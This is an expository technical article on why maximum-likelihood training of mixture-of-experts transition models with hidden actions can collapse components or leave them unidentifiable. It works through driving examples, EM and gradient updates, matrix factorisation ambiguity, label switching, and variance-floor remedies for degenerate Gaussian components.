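# Why maximum-likelihood training can collapse the components of mixture-of-experts transition models, and what prevents it

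## The model, its likelihood and the forms of collapse

A transition model takes the current observation o, such as a video frame, and returns a probability distribution over the next observation o′. A robot or planning program needs a version that also takes an action a, written p(o′|o,a), to compare the effects of different actions. Machine-learning researchers call such systems world models, and *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) defines them partly by the requirement that they reflect the consequences of an agent's actions.

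Much of the video that could be used to train such a model has no action labels. For example, if several drivers film the road ahead but don't record their pedal or steering inputs, the data show what happened and who was driving, but not what the driver did. *OneLA* (2026) learns actions from unlabeled driving, game, navigation and robot video. A mixture-of-experts transition model handles the missing actions by combining k component predictors, each meant to represent one hidden action, such as braking. Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the components and their weights to make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible. It can do this well even when collapse occurs, meaning that components fall out of use or become copies of one another.

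### The mixture

The model has the form

p(o′|o,e) = Σₐ π(a|o,e) p(o′|o,a).

Here e is the demonstrator, the person or agent that produced the recording. Each p(o′|o,a) is a component, or expert, that predicts the effect of hidden action a. The weights π(a|o,e), which are nonnegative and sum to one, form the gate. The gate is also called the policy because it represents how demonstrator e chooses actions. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) studies this model with k known. The model requires that all demonstrators share the same components and that a demonstrator's identity affect the next observation only through the action. The second condition would fail if one driver's car had worn brakes, since pressing the brake pedal would then have a different effect.

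In an invented example, three drivers each come up behind a slower car, and the gap closes, holds or widens. There are two hidden actions, one of which is braking. Driver A brakes 90% of the time, B 50% and C 20%.

| Gap | If braking | If keeping speed | Driver A | Driver B | Driver C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| closes | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| holds | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
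| widens | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

The data reveal only the last three columns. The first two, and the braking rates, are what the model has to infer.

This model draws each hidden action independently of earlier ones, given the frame and the driver. In a hidden Markov model, the probability of each hidden state depends on the previous one. Switching dynamical systems attach separate dynamics to each hidden state, or regime. In the recurrent kind, which *End-to-End Identifiable Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems* (Balsells-Rodas, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) studies, the probability of a switch also depends on the system's previous continuous state. These models still predict the next step with a mixture, but they weight each regime by its probability given all observations so far, and they use no demonstrator label. *Variational Learning for Switching State-Space Models* notes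 that its model can be derived from a mixture of experts by making both the experts and the gate recurrent.

In large language models, "mixture of experts" usually means something else. The layer in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) uses a gate to pick a few small networks for each input, then combines their outputs using the gate weights. *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (2025) also writes the transformer version as a weighted sum. These layers average vectors, whereas the transition model averages probability densities. At a fork where half the drivers bear left and half bear right, the average of the two predicted positions is at the barrier in the middle, while the mixture density keeps two separate peaks. In *Information Maximizing Curriculum* (2023), Blessing, Celik and colleagues call predicting the middle position mode averaging and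 warn that it can make a robot's behaviour dangerous.

### Likelihood, responsibilities and learning

Given n recorded transitions, training minimises the average negative log-likelihood

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ log Σₐ π(a|oᵢ,eᵢ) p(o′ᵢ|oᵢ,a).

The sum over actions sits inside the logarithm, so L scores the blend and contains no term for any component by itself. To decide which component should learn from which transition, one needs the responsibility, the probability, given the outcome, that component a produced it. Bayes' rule gives

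rᵢₐ = π(a|oᵢ,eᵢ) p(o′ᵢ|oᵢ,a) / Σ_b π(b|oᵢ,eᵢ) p(o′ᵢ|oᵢ,b).

If the gap widens in front of driver B, the responsibility of the braking component is 0.5 × 0.7 / 0.40 = 0.875. For driver C, who seldom brakes, the same outcome gives a responsibility of 0.2 × 0.7 / 0.22 ≈ 0.64.

Expectation-maximisation (EM) alternates between computing responsibilities and using them to refit the model. Suppose driver B meets the slower car four times, and the gap widens twice, holds once and closes once. The E-step gives the braking component a responsibility of 0.875 for each widening, 0.40 for the hold and 0.14 for the closing. The M-step then sets B's weight on braking to that component's average responsibility over the four transitions, 0.57, up from 0.50. It also re-estimates each component from the outcomes, weighting each outcome by that component's responsibility for it. If these four transitions are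 the only data, the braking component's probability of a widening gap rises from 0.70 to 0.76 and the other component's from 0.10 to 0.15.

The blend now assigns 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 to the three outcomes, which exactly matches the observed frequencies. One step has lowered L from 1.07 to 1.04 nats (units of natural logarithm), the lowest value these data allow, while the components are still close to where they began. A different starting point would have reached the same L with different components. If the two components had been identical at the start, they would have stayed identical.

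The M-step is harder with many drivers and a neural network for the gate. The objective still splits into one term for the gate and one for each expert, so one can refit them separately (*A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning*, 2026). The gate's term generally has no closed-form solution, and that paper instead uses a regression update that takes less computation, which makes its procedure a generalised EM rather than an exact one.

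Most current models use gradient steps instead. Suppose the gate computes its weights by a softmax, exponentiating a score sₐ (a logit) for each component and normalising. For one transition the derivatives of the log-likelihood are then

∂ log p / ∂sₐ = rₐ − πₐ and ∂ log p / ∂μₐ = rₐ (o′ − μₐ) / σₐ²,

the second holding for a Gaussian component with mean μₐ and variance σₐ². Jacobs and Jordan (1991), in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, derived both. The logit moves by responsibility minus gate weight, and each expert corrects its error only in proportion to its responsibility. For driver B and a widening gap, the braking logit rises by 0.375 times the learning rate and the other falls by as much; at a learning rate of 1, B's weight on braking goes from 0.50 to 0.68. A component with a responsibility near zero learns almost nothing. Jacobs and Jordan wanted this competition,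 because it leads different experts to take on different training cases. Their network's final output was an average of the experts' outputs, but they trained it on the mixture likelihood.

The gradient with respect to the variance is rₐ[(o′ − μₐ)² − σₐ²] / 2σₐ⁴ (Jacobs, 2008, *Mixtures-of-Experts*), which moves the variance towards the squared error. If a component fits its only data point perfectly, that error is zero, so nothing stops the variance from shrinking towards zero.

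### The matrix form

Fix one observation o and suppose that there are finitely many possible outcomes. Write each demonstrator's outcome distribution as a column of a matrix P, each component as a column of T, and each policy as a column of Π. The mixture formula becomes

P = TΠ.

With N outcomes, m demonstrators and k components, P is N × m, T is N × k and Π is k × m, and every column sums to one. In the driving example, T is the table's first two columns of numbers and P is the last three. The first row of Π is (0.9, 0.5, 0.2) and the second is (0.1, 0.5, 0.8). Data can at best determine P, and learning hidden actions means factoring P into T and Π.

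The determinant of a Gram matrix, a matrix of inner products, measures how far apart the columns of T or the rows of Π lie. det(TᵀT) is the squared volume spanned by the components, and it is zero when they are linearly dependent. det(ΠΠᵀ) is the same measure for the rows of the policy matrix. Here the two determinants are 0.21 and 0.74. For continuous observations such as images, Schur replaces the inner product of two columns with the average similarity between outcomes drawn from the two components, as scored by a kernel function.

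### Four forms of collapse

A component can go unused. Each component's usage share uₐ is its average gate weight over the data. The usage entropy −Σ uₐ log uₐ ranges from zero, when one component has all the weight, to log k, when all k components have equal shares. The exponential of this entropy is an effective number of components. The largest share is a cruder check but easier to read.

Nowlan and Hinton (1991), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, report an early case with the same structure as the drivers. They trained ten experts to recognise vowels from 75 speakers, giving the speaker's identity to the gate and only the sound frequencies to the experts. In a typical run, assigning each speaker to the expert the gate favoured, six experts took 42.7%, 28.0%, 17.3%, 8.0%, 2.7% and 1.3% of the speakers, and four took none. The entropy is 1.38 nats out of a possible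 2.30, or about four effective experts. The busiest expert had most of the men and another had most of the children. Low usage is a fault only when the idle component should have represented part of the data, and here Nowlan and Hinton credit the pruning of surplus experts with part of the system's good generalisation.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded a much worse case in *Co-Evolving Latent Action World Models*. They trained a pretrained video generator together with a new inverse dynamics model, a network that infers the latent action from two successive frames. The share of available action codes in use rose briefly and then dropped to zero, the most-used code came to account for nearly 100% of usage, and the entropy of code usage fell to zero.

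Components can also duplicate one another, so that p(o′|o,a) and p(o′|o,b) are nearly the same for two different labels. Usage entropy does not detect this, since both copies can be used equally often, but det(TᵀT) does, because it falls to zero. The determinant is also zero when one component is an exact blend of others, and comparing components in pairs helps distinguish this from duplication. Some duplication is correct. When a car is already standing still, braking and doing nothing have the same effect, and as Schur points out, no method could separate two such actions at that observation. A near-zero determinant is therefore evidence of collapse only when it occurs across many observations.

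In the third form, the components stay distinct but the policies become nearly identical, so the model treats all drivers alike. If all three drivers braked half the time, usage entropy would be at its maximum and det(TᵀT) would still be 0.21, but det(ΠΠᵀ) would be zero. The policy determinant also falls to zero when a component goes unused, because that component's row of Π is then all zeros. With fewer demonstrators than components, it is zero whatever the policies are. It also grows with the number of demonstrators, so its values are comparable only between models with the same m and k.

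The last form arises with continuous observations, where a density can exceed one. A Gaussian component can centre on a single data point and shrink its variance towards zero, which makes its density at that point grow without limit. Monitoring the smallest variance of any component, or the smallest eigenvalue if the covariance matrices are full, can reveal this collapse.

### Why held-out likelihood misses most of this

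The usual check on a predictive model is its likelihood on held-out transitions. For a fixed observation, this likelihood depends on T and Π only through their product, P. If we add a third component to the driving example that copies the braking one, and split each driver's braking weight between the two, P stays the same, and so does the likelihood of any data set. Adding a component with zero weight changes nothing either. A component that has shrunk onto one training frame can raise the held-out loss only slightly if its weight is small. Adding one with a gate weight of 0.01, and scaling the other components' weights by 0.99, raises the loss on a held-out transition by at most −log 0.99, about 0.01 nats.

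Near-identical policies are easier to detect, at least in principle. Schur states that a model trained on likelihood alone can explain the data with collapsed actions or nearly identical policies, even when the true structure is identifiable, meaning that the distribution of the data determines it up to relabelling. This cannot describe an exact fit with complete collapse. If P has rank k, as Schur's theorem for finite observation spaces assumes, neither T nor Π can be degenerate, because the rank of a product is never greater than the rank of either factor. The warning applies to approximate fits, which are all that finite data allow. In the driving example, giving all three drivers the same forecast raises the expected held-out loss from 1.00 to 1.08 nats. Anyone who had both numbers would notice the difference, but in practice one sees only the 1.08 and cannot know that 1.00 was attainable.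 The penalty disappears if the frame reveals the driver, for example through the shape of the bonnet, because a component can then learn each driver's habits from o and the policies need not differ.

### What a collapsed model cannot predict

A collapsed model may be good enough for forecasting what these drivers will do next, but not for predicting what would happen if a driver did something else. Suppose both components have collapsed onto the average outcome of the three drivers. The model then puts the chance of a widening gap at 0.42 whether driver C brakes or keeps speed, so a planner using it has no reason to prefer braking, even though the true chance is 0.70 if C brakes and 0.10 if C keeps speed.

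Kim states the general principle that accurate passive prediction does not determine what would happen under other actions without interventions or further assumptions. Kim lists "treating passive continuation likelihood as intervention evidence" among the common mistakes of evaluation, and recommends tests that substitute a different action and check the predicted result. *World Models as Native Latent Action Models* (2026) reports such a failure in a large video model. The pretrained model could already generate a plausible future from the first frame, and when its developers trained it further on video from the same domain, it made no use of the latent action.

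## What the likelihood cannot tell apart

Even when no component collapses, a perfect fit can leave the effects of the hidden actions undetermined. Schur proves this first for a single demonstrator, with a two-outcome example. Suppose that from some observation the demonstrator reaches each outcome half the time. Two models predict this split, and in both the demonstrator picks each of two actions half the time. In the first model, each action always leads to its own outcome. In the second, each action leads to that outcome three quarters of the time and to the other outcome the rest of the time. Swapping the names of the actions doesn't turn one model into the other. Schur compares the problem to watching a video of a television that keeps changing channel, which would look the same whether the television was faulty or someone was using a remote control.

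A model in which both actions lead to a 50/50 split fits just as well, so with one demonstrator, complete collapse does not lower the likelihood.

Seeing several outcomes of the same hidden action would help tell the components apart. *Identifiability of Finite Mixtures of Multinomial Logit Models* (Grün and Leisch, 2008) shows that a mixture of up to S categorical distributions is identifiable if some individual supplies at least 2S − 1 outcomes from the same component. For two actions, three outcomes are enough. But the transition model draws a new action at every step, so each draw yields only one outcome. Grün and Leisch point out that a mixture of two components is then equivalent to a single component.

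*Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) illustrates the difference with two simulated data sets, each containing 500 yes-or-no trials with hidden success rates of 0.27 and 0.82. The trials came in groups that shared a hidden rate. With groups of five, the estimates clustered around the true values, but with groups of two, they spread out along a curve of different pairs of rates.

### Two drivers and a curve of exact fits

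Schur's way out is to compare demonstrators. With several of them, P has several columns, and the same components have to reproduce all of them. This narrows the choice of model but usually doesn't settle it. For any invertible k × k matrix S,

P = TΠ = (TS)(S⁻¹Π).

The likelihood depends only on P, so TS and S⁻¹Π fit exactly as well as T and Π, provided their entries are still valid probabilities.

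Take two new drivers, X and Y, and suppose that the gap to the car ahead can only widen or close. It widens 60% of the time for X and 40% of the time for Y, so their outcome distributions are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). There are two hidden actions. Let the gap widen with probability ½ + s under action 1 and ½ − s under action 2, and let X choose action 1 with probability ½ + t and Y with probability ½ − t. The model's chance of a widening gap for X is then

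(½ + s)(½ + t) + (½ − s)(½ − t) = ½ + 2st.

This equals 0.6 whenever st = 0.05, which makes the chance of Y 0.4, as it should be. Since no probability can exceed one, s and t can each be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5.

| s | t | Gap widens under action 1 / action 2 | X / Y chooses action 1 | det(TᵀT) | det(ΠΠᵀ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.60 / 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
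| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 / 0.40 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

In the top row, each action has a deterministic outcome and the two drivers' policies are similar. In the bottom row, each driver sticks to a single action and the two actions have similar effects. A planner would draw very different conclusions from the two models, because switching from action 2 to action 1 raises the chance of a widening gap by 100 percentage points in the top row and by 20 in the bottom row. Both models fit the data from X and Y equally well, however much of it is collected.

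The matrix S with 1.5 on the diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere turns the second row into the top one by replacing T with TS and Π with S⁻¹Π. S has negative entries, but TS and S⁻¹Π do not, and only their entries need to be probabilities. This multiplies det(TᵀT) by det(S)² and divides det(ΠΠᵀ) by the same amount, so their product is the same in every exact fit, here 0.04. Making the components more distinct therefore makes the policies more similar, and vice versa.

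The table shows only the symmetric solutions. Across all solutions, the chance of widening can be anything from 0.6 to 1 under action 1 and, independently, anything from 0 to 0.4 under action 2. If the values are 1 and 0.4, for example, X takes action 1 a third of the time and Y never does. Gourieroux and Jasiak (2022), in *Structural Modelling of Dynamic Networks and Identifying Maximum Likelihood*, show that when all the entries of the true factors are positive, the exact factorisations form a set with k(k − 1) free parameters, which is two for X and Y and 90 for a model with ten actions.

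The same problem arises in other fields under other names. Social scientists split tables of proportions into latent budgets, and geologists split the grain sizes in sediment samples into end members, the source materials that wind or tides have mixed. Qi, van der Heijden and Prins (2025), in *Nonnegative matrix factorizations and related compositional models*, prove that the factorisation is unique in one of these models exactly when it is unique in the others. One of their examples is a table of self-rated health by gender. Men make up 54.8% of the people in very good health and 37.9% of those in very bad health, with the other three groups in between. Two latent groups that are 54.8% and 37.9% male reproduce the table exactly, which is called the inner extreme solution. An all-male group and an all-female group also reproduce it exactly, which is called the outer extreme solution. For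 X and Y, the inner solution is the bottom row of the table above and the outer solution is the top row.

For k = 2, Gourieroux and Jasiak also work out when the ambiguity disappears. In the driving case, this requires one outcome that only braking can produce, another that only keeping speed can produce, one driver who always brakes and one who never does. Drivers A, B and C from the earlier example don't meet this condition. Their data fit any model in which the chance of a widening gap is between 0.64 and 0.82 with braking, and between 0 and 0.22 without it. The true values are 0.70 and 0.10. So the data establish that one action widens the gap more often than the other, but the difference could be anywhere from 42 to 82 percentage points.

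### Where training ends up

The likelihood for data like these has a long ridge of equally good solutions instead of separate peaks. Gourieroux and Jasiak show that, as the data grow, maximum-likelihood estimates approach the set of exact factorisations but not necessarily the true one. The estimates can depend on the starting values. Newton's method fails because it must invert the matrix of second derivatives, which is singular along the ridge. Gradient descent and EM still work, but they stop at whichever part of the ridge they reach first.

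This problem isn't visible in the training curve. Grün and Leisch fitted mixtures by EM to simulated data and noted that, in the unidentifiable designs, the log-likelihood converges even though the parameter estimates don't. Their estimates from 100 samples with only one outcome per individual varied widely. An easy way to look for the same problem is to train a model from several starting points, match the component labels, and compare the components. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than disagreement, though, since similar networks may converge to the same arbitrary solution.

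How far the likelihood determines the components also depends on their form. *Identifiable Markov Switching Models with Instantaneous Effects and Exponential Families* (2026) restates a 1968 theorem by Yakowitz and Spragins. Finite mixtures of distributions from a given family are identifiable up to relabelling if and only if every finite set of distinct members of the family is linearly independent. Unrestricted distributions over two outcomes do not meet this condition, because (0.6, 0.4) is a mixture of (1, 0) and (0, 1). Gaussians do, so if each component is a single Gaussian, the shape of the outcome distribution can determine the components even with one demonstrator.

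But the answer then depends on the assumed shape. Suppose braking has one effect on dry asphalt and another on ice, and the camera can't show the difference. The outcomes of braking then have two peaks, and a Gaussian mixture may well assign a component to each peak instead of one to each action. Schur's estimator also allows each component to be a mixture itself, which would accommodate both peaks, but this flexibility brings the ambiguity back.

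### The price of complete collapse

The near-collapse in the table does not lower the likelihood, so Schur's warning about collapsed actions and nearly identical policies can apply even to an exact fit. When P has rank k, complete collapse rules out an exact fit and so must lower the likelihood.

The loss is easy to calculate when k = 2. Whether the components or the policies have collapsed, the model gives every driver the same forecast. The best single forecast is the average p̄ of the drivers' outcome distributions pₑ, weighted by each driver's share wₑ of the data. Compared with the true model, it raises the expected loss at observation o by

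H(p̄) − Σₑ wₑ H(pₑ) = Σₑ wₑ KL(pₑ ‖ p̄) = I(e; o′ | o).

Here H is entropy and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected loss from forecasting with p̄ when the truth is pₑ. I(e; o′ | o) is the mutual information between driver and outcome at that observation, which measures how much knowing the driver improves predictions of the outcome, on average.

With equal amounts of data from X and Y, the average forecast is 50/50, which raises the expected loss by 0.693 − 0.673 = 0.020 nats per transition. Over 150 transitions the difference averages about 3 nats, which corresponds to the true model making the data roughly 20 times as probable as the collapsed one does. But in about one in ten sets of 150 new transitions, the collapsed forecast would score better than the true probabilities by chance.

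If two equally represented drivers have probabilities Δ above and below an average of one half, collapse lowers the expected log-likelihood by about 2Δ² nats per transition. For X and Y, Δ is 0.1. If it were 0.01, so that the gap widened 51% of the time for one driver and 49% for the other, the loss would be only 0.0002 nats per transition and would take 15,000 transitions to reach 3 nats. Partial collapse reduces the likelihood even less. A model that predicts 55% for X and 45% for Y has lost half of the difference between them, but its loss is about 0.005 nats per transition, a quarter of the loss from full collapse.

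With more than two components, losing one doesn't necessarily make all the forecasts identical. The likelihood falls only to the extent that the remaining components can't reproduce the differences between demonstrators. An action that every demonstrator takes about equally often may contribute very little to those differences, so a model can lose that action's component with almost no drop in likelihood.

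Near-collapse and complete collapse both become harder to rule out as the demonstrators grow more alike. When Δ is 0.01, there is an exact fit in which one driver takes action 1 with probability 0.51 and the other with probability 0.49, and making the two policies identical barely lowers the likelihood.

Collapse lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.020 nats per transition, so if training adds a penalty that favors collapse by more than this, the penalty will outweigh the evidence against collapse in the data from X and Y. Schur's criterion for choosing among exact fits selects the components that span the smallest volume, which recovers the true model under certain conditions on the policies. This criterion avoids collapse only as long as the fit has to be exact. Even when distinct components would give a lower loss, training may not find them, because components that start out identical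 can stay identical.

### Observations that occur only once

These calculations assume many recordings of both drivers from the same observation. Camera frames almost never repeat exactly, so the data usually contain one driver and one outcome for each frame. This is the single-demonstrator problem again, but with one sample from the distribution instead of the full distribution. Only the network connects different frames, by giving similar outputs for similar inputs.

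This smoothness makes it possible to estimate P by pooling nearby frames, but it doesn't determine how P factorises, because the matrix S can also vary smoothly with the observation. Suppose X and Y have the same outcome probabilities on every road. A model could set s to 0.5 on dry roads and lower it gradually to 0.1 as the road gets wetter, while raising t from 0.1 to 0.5 to keep st at 0.05. All its forecasts would be correct, but a planner using it would treat the choice of action as deciding everything on a dry road and mattering little on a wet one.

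Too much smoothness can also hide the differences between demonstrators. Suppose the gap widens 60% of the time for driver X and 40% for driver Y on motorways, and the rates are reversed in towns. If the network can't separate the two settings, it predicts a 50% chance for both drivers, and collapse does not lower the likelihood. A more flexible network can separate them, but it has less data for each. With a difference as small as the one between X and Y, it needs about 150 transitions in each setting before the evidence against collapse in that setting reaches 3 nats. Schur's theorems avoid this difficulty by assuming that each demonstrator's outcome distribution is known exactly at every observation. Schur describes the proposed training objective as a practical surrogate for that ideal problem.

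A stronger assumption can remove the ambiguity without demonstrator labels. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (Lachapelle, 2025) assumes that each action has exactly one outcome in each state. For X and Y, that would leave only the top row of the table. The assumption suits a simulated game with no randomness better than a road, where the gap also depends on what the driver ahead does.

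### Relabelling

Some of the freedom in the model is harmless. If "action 1" and "action 2" swap names everywhere, the forecasts and the effects of the actions stay the same. A model with k components has k! equally good labellings. *Introduction to finite mixtures* (2017) concludes that one can estimate only quantities that don't depend on the labels. The effect of the component most likely to widen the gap meets this condition, whereas the effect of "component 1" changes with the labelling. Moving along the st = 0.05 curve is not harmless, because it changes the effects themselves.

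Labels become a problem when their meaning changes from one observation to another. In Lachapelle's example, a robot's latent action 1 means "left" in one state and "right" in another. The model may predict the effect of each latent action correctly in both states. But translating latent actions into real commands then requires learning a separate translation for different states, which Lachapelle expects to take more labelled data than learning a single one.

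A regression example in *Mixtures of Experts Models* shows how the swap arises. Two equally common groups follow different straight lines. The groups' average outcomes are 2 and 1 when the input is 0, and 4 and −1 when it is 1. If the data contain only these two inputs, one can join 2 to 4 and 1 to −1, or join 2 to −1 and 1 to 4, and both pairs of lines fit perfectly. Data at a third input rule out the false pair. At an input of 2, for example, the true lines give 6 and −3, whereas the false ones give −4 and 7. This works because the lines must be straight, but a neural network doesn't have that restriction. Known, unequal group sizes would also prevent the swap in this example, but they don't help in a transition model whose gate can change its weights with the observation, because the weights can swap along with the components.

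Continuity can replace straightness here. Schur assumes that the true and learned components match at every observation, up to a permutation that might vary between observations, and that both change continuously with the observation. The true components must also differ from one another everywhere. Let δ be the smallest distance between two true components at some starting observation. Close enough to that observation, every true and learned component has moved by less than δ/4. Each learned component is therefore within δ/2 of the true component it matched at the start, and more than δ/2 from all the others, so the matching can't change. If the observation space is connected, meaning that it is all one piece, the same matching holds throughout.

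Both conditions can fail in ordinary driving data. A model could label braking "action 1" when the car moves forward and "action 2" when it reverses. The car has to stop between the two, and when it is stopped, braking and coasting have the same effect, so the two components can swap there without a discontinuity. Gaps in the data can cause the same problem. If the recordings include motorways and car parks but nothing in between, Schur's argument gives a consistent labelling within each, but the labels can differ between them.

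Lachapelle reaches a similar result for models that use an encoder to infer the action from two successive observations. The result requires that the dynamics and the encoder's output probabilities be continuous, that different actions always have different effects, and that the states in which the demonstrators take any given action form a connected region. Lachapelle conjectures, but does not test, that encoders which always output a single discrete code, a common design in practice, could switch from one labelling to another even where the states are connected.

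When the hidden variable persists over time, labels can be aligned without continuity. In *Identification Of Mixtures Of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, Higgins and Jochmans (2023) study people of several hidden types who move between a finite number of states. Earlier methods could recover each type's transitions out of every state, but the types were ordered arbitrarily and separately in each state, so nobody could tell which transitions belonged to the same type. Higgins and Jochmans link the labels across states by following people from one state to the next, since a person's type doesn't change. Four successive observations are enough if the types behave differently enough. In Schur's model, a driver's hidden action can't link the labels this way, because the driver chooses it afresh at every step.

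Recorded actions for a few transitions can resolve any remaining ambiguity about the labels. If the data fall into disconnected pieces, such as the motorways and car parks, each piece needs its own labelled transitions.

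## Components that shrink onto single data points

In the driving examples so far, outcomes were categories. If the data instead give the change in the gap in metres, and each component is a Gaussian with its own mean and variance, the likelihood has no maximum.

Suppose one component is centred on a single recorded change x₁ and the other is wide enough to cover all the data. The first component adds w/(σ√(2π)) to the density at x₁, where w is its weight and σ its standard deviation. With a weight of 0.01 and a σ of 10⁻⁶ metres, this is about 3,989, whose logarithm is 8.3. Each further tenfold reduction in σ adds 2.3 nats to the log-density at x₁. The wide component keeps the density at every other observation above a fixed level, so the total log-likelihood grows without limit as σ shrinks.

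*Consistency of the MLE under mixture models* (Chen, 2016) writes out such a sequence of models and answers the common objection that an observation has zero probability of falling exactly on a component's mean. That is true of a mean chosen in advance, but here the mean is chosen after the data are observed.

Even a much wider spike can give a higher likelihood than a good model. Suppose there are 1,000 observations, the model gives x₁ a density of 0.2, and it has a component it does not need. Moving that component to x₁ with a weight of 0.001 lowers the total log-likelihood of the other observations by at most 1 nat. The gain at x₁ exceeds this once σ falls below about a millimetre.

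A component can also shrink onto two observations a millimetre apart. Placing one midway between them, with a σ of half a millimetre and a weight of 0.002, raises the log-likelihood by about 1.5 nats. Among 1,000 draws from a standard Gaussian, roughly 280 pairs lie that close together. The likelihood stays finite here, so the result looks like an ordinary fit.

*A data driven equivariant approach to constrained Gaussian mixture modeling* (2016) traces the discovery that the likelihood is unbounded to Kiefer and Wolfowitz in 1956 and Day in 1969. Day also noticed that small, tight groups of points create spurious maxima, according to *Maximum likelihood estimation in constrained parameter spaces for mixtures of factor analyzers* (2013). Kiefer proved in 1978 that one of the local maxima approaches the true parameters as the data grow. But the likelihood may have many local maxima, and the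 highest may be spurious.

### How EM reaches a spike

The M-step sets a component's variance to its average squared error, weighted by responsibility. Suppose a narrow component with a weight of 0.1 and a σ of 0.2 metres sits on an observation whose only near neighbour is a metre away. The other component has a density of 0.1 at both points. The narrow component's responsibility is 0.69 for its own observation and 0.000008 for the neighbour, so the M-step cuts σ to 0.0035 metres. At the next step, its responsibility for the neighbour is too small for a computer to represent, so σ becomes zero.

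*Degeneracy in the maximum likelihood estimation of univariate Gaussian mixtures with EM* (Biernacki and Chrétien, 2003) proves that EM has a region of attraction around spikes, where a component has shrunk onto a single data point, and converges to them extremely fast. *Pitfalls in Mixtures from the Clustering Angle* (Biernacki, Castellan and colleagues, 2016) bounds the component's variance after the next iteration by (α/σ²) exp(−β/σ²), where σ² is its current variance and α and β are positive constants. It also shows that a run can start with large variances, move slowly for many iterations and then collapse within a few.

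In *Inference for Normal Mixtures in Mean and Variance*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2007) measured how often a component's variance goes to zero when EM starts from the true parameters. With two overlapping components and 100 observations, this happened in 46 of 5,000 runs. With 300 observations, it happened once. Biernacki and Chrétien defend the usual practice of restarting EM from a random point after a collapse, because a failed run ends quickly. Restarts are less attractive for a large neural network, and a check for zero variances does not catch a component that has collapsed onto two nearby points.

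*Penalized maximum likelihood for multivariate Gaussian mixture* reports that more dimensions make collapse more likely and more data make it less likely. A component with a full covariance matrix collapses if its variance shrinks to zero in just one direction. For example, if a component predicts a 64-number summary of the next frame and is responsible for only 64 transitions, those outcomes always lie in a flat subspace of at most 63 dimensions, so the likelihood can grow without limit.

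### Variance heads and constant coordinates

Mixture density networks are neural networks that output the weights, means and variances of a Gaussian mixture. Even a single component can degenerate through the variance head, the part of the network that outputs the variances. Most frames have only one recorded outcome, so a flexible enough network can predict each one exactly and shrink the variance at every training frame. Unlike a spike with a tiny weight, this shows up in the held-out loss. If σ is 0.01 metres and the prediction is off by 0.1 metres, the squared-error term alone adds 50 nats to the loss.

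Gradient descent reaches such a solution less smoothly than EM. With respect to log σ, the variance gradient given earlier is r(e²/σ² − 1) for a prediction error e. When the error is zero and the responsibility r is 1, a learning rate of 0.001 shrinks σ tenfold in about 2,300 steps. But the gradient on the mean contains a factor of 1/σ², so if gradient descent adjusts the mean directly at that learning rate, its steps overshoot once σ is below about 0.022 metres. Any small error then grows and pushes the variance back up.

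This obstacle disappears for coordinates that never change, such as pixels that always show the same part of the bonnet, because the network can learn them exactly. Each tenfold reduction in σ on one such pixel raises the log-likelihood by 2.3 nats per transition, over a hundred times the 0.020 nats lost to complete collapse in the example of drivers X and Y. Repeated data cause similar trouble. *On Convergence Problems of the EM Algorithm for Finite Gaussian Mixtures* (Archambeau, Lee and Verleysen) traces EM's numerical difficulties to outliers and repeated samples.

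Constant pixels can also distort the responsibilities. Suppose the braking component's σ is half the other component's on ten constant pixels. Its density on those pixels is then 1,024 times as high, whatever the car does. By comparison, a widening gap favours braking by only 7 to 1 in the first driving example. With equal gate weights, the braking component therefore gets more than 99% of the responsibility for almost every transition, and the other component learns almost nothing.

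Ordinary weight penalties don't prevent this collapse. *Regularized Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Feature Selection in Mixtures-of-Experts Models* (Chamroukhi and Huynh, 2018) mentions priors as a way to avoid singularities, but its own penalties apply to the regression coefficients and the gate. A component can fit one observation exactly with finite coefficients, so the penalty stays finite while the likelihood grows without bound as the component's variance shrinks toward zero.

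### Why discrete outcomes are immune

A categorical component assigns probabilities, which can't exceed one, so the log-likelihood can't exceed zero. A component can still put all its probability on one outcome, but this raises the likelihood by only a finite amount. The same holds for a video model that predicts discrete codes instead of pixel values.

Rounding the data does not by itself stop Gaussian components from collapsing. In *Degeneracy in the Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Univariate Gaussian Mixtures*, Biernacki (2007) studies data grouped into intervals, where a component's probability for an interval is the area under its curve. The likelihood is then bounded, but its maximum can still be a spike inside one interval. Biernacki and colleagues give an example with butterfly wings measured to the nearest millimetre, where a fit with a spike has a higher log-likelihood (−57.86)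 than an ordinary fit (−62.24). EM moves very slowly near such a spike, so it can seem to have converged.

### Variance floors

The simplest remedy is to require every variance to be at least σ²_min. A variance head can do this by computing

σₐ²(o) = σ²_min + log(1 + exp(vₐ(o))),

where vₐ(o) is the network's raw output. With a floor of 0.05 metres on σ, a spike with a weight of 0.001 adds less than 0.01 to the density at x₁. Since the rest of the model already gives 0.2 there, the spike no longer pays. On constant pixels, all the components can reach the same floor, and then those pixels no longer affect the responsibilities.

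Even with a small floor on σ, maximum likelihood can be consistent, meaning that the estimates approach the truth as the number of data points n grows. Tanaka (2018), in *Strong consistency of MLE for finite mixtures of location-scale distributions*, restates an earlier theorem by Tanaka and Takemura that allows the floor to shrink as fast as exp(−nᵈ), for any d between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes that the model has exactly as many components as the truth, so a spike uses up a component needed to fit the rest of the data. The spike raises the log-likelihood by roughly nᵈ nats, but losing the component lowers it by an amount proportional to n, which is eventually larger.

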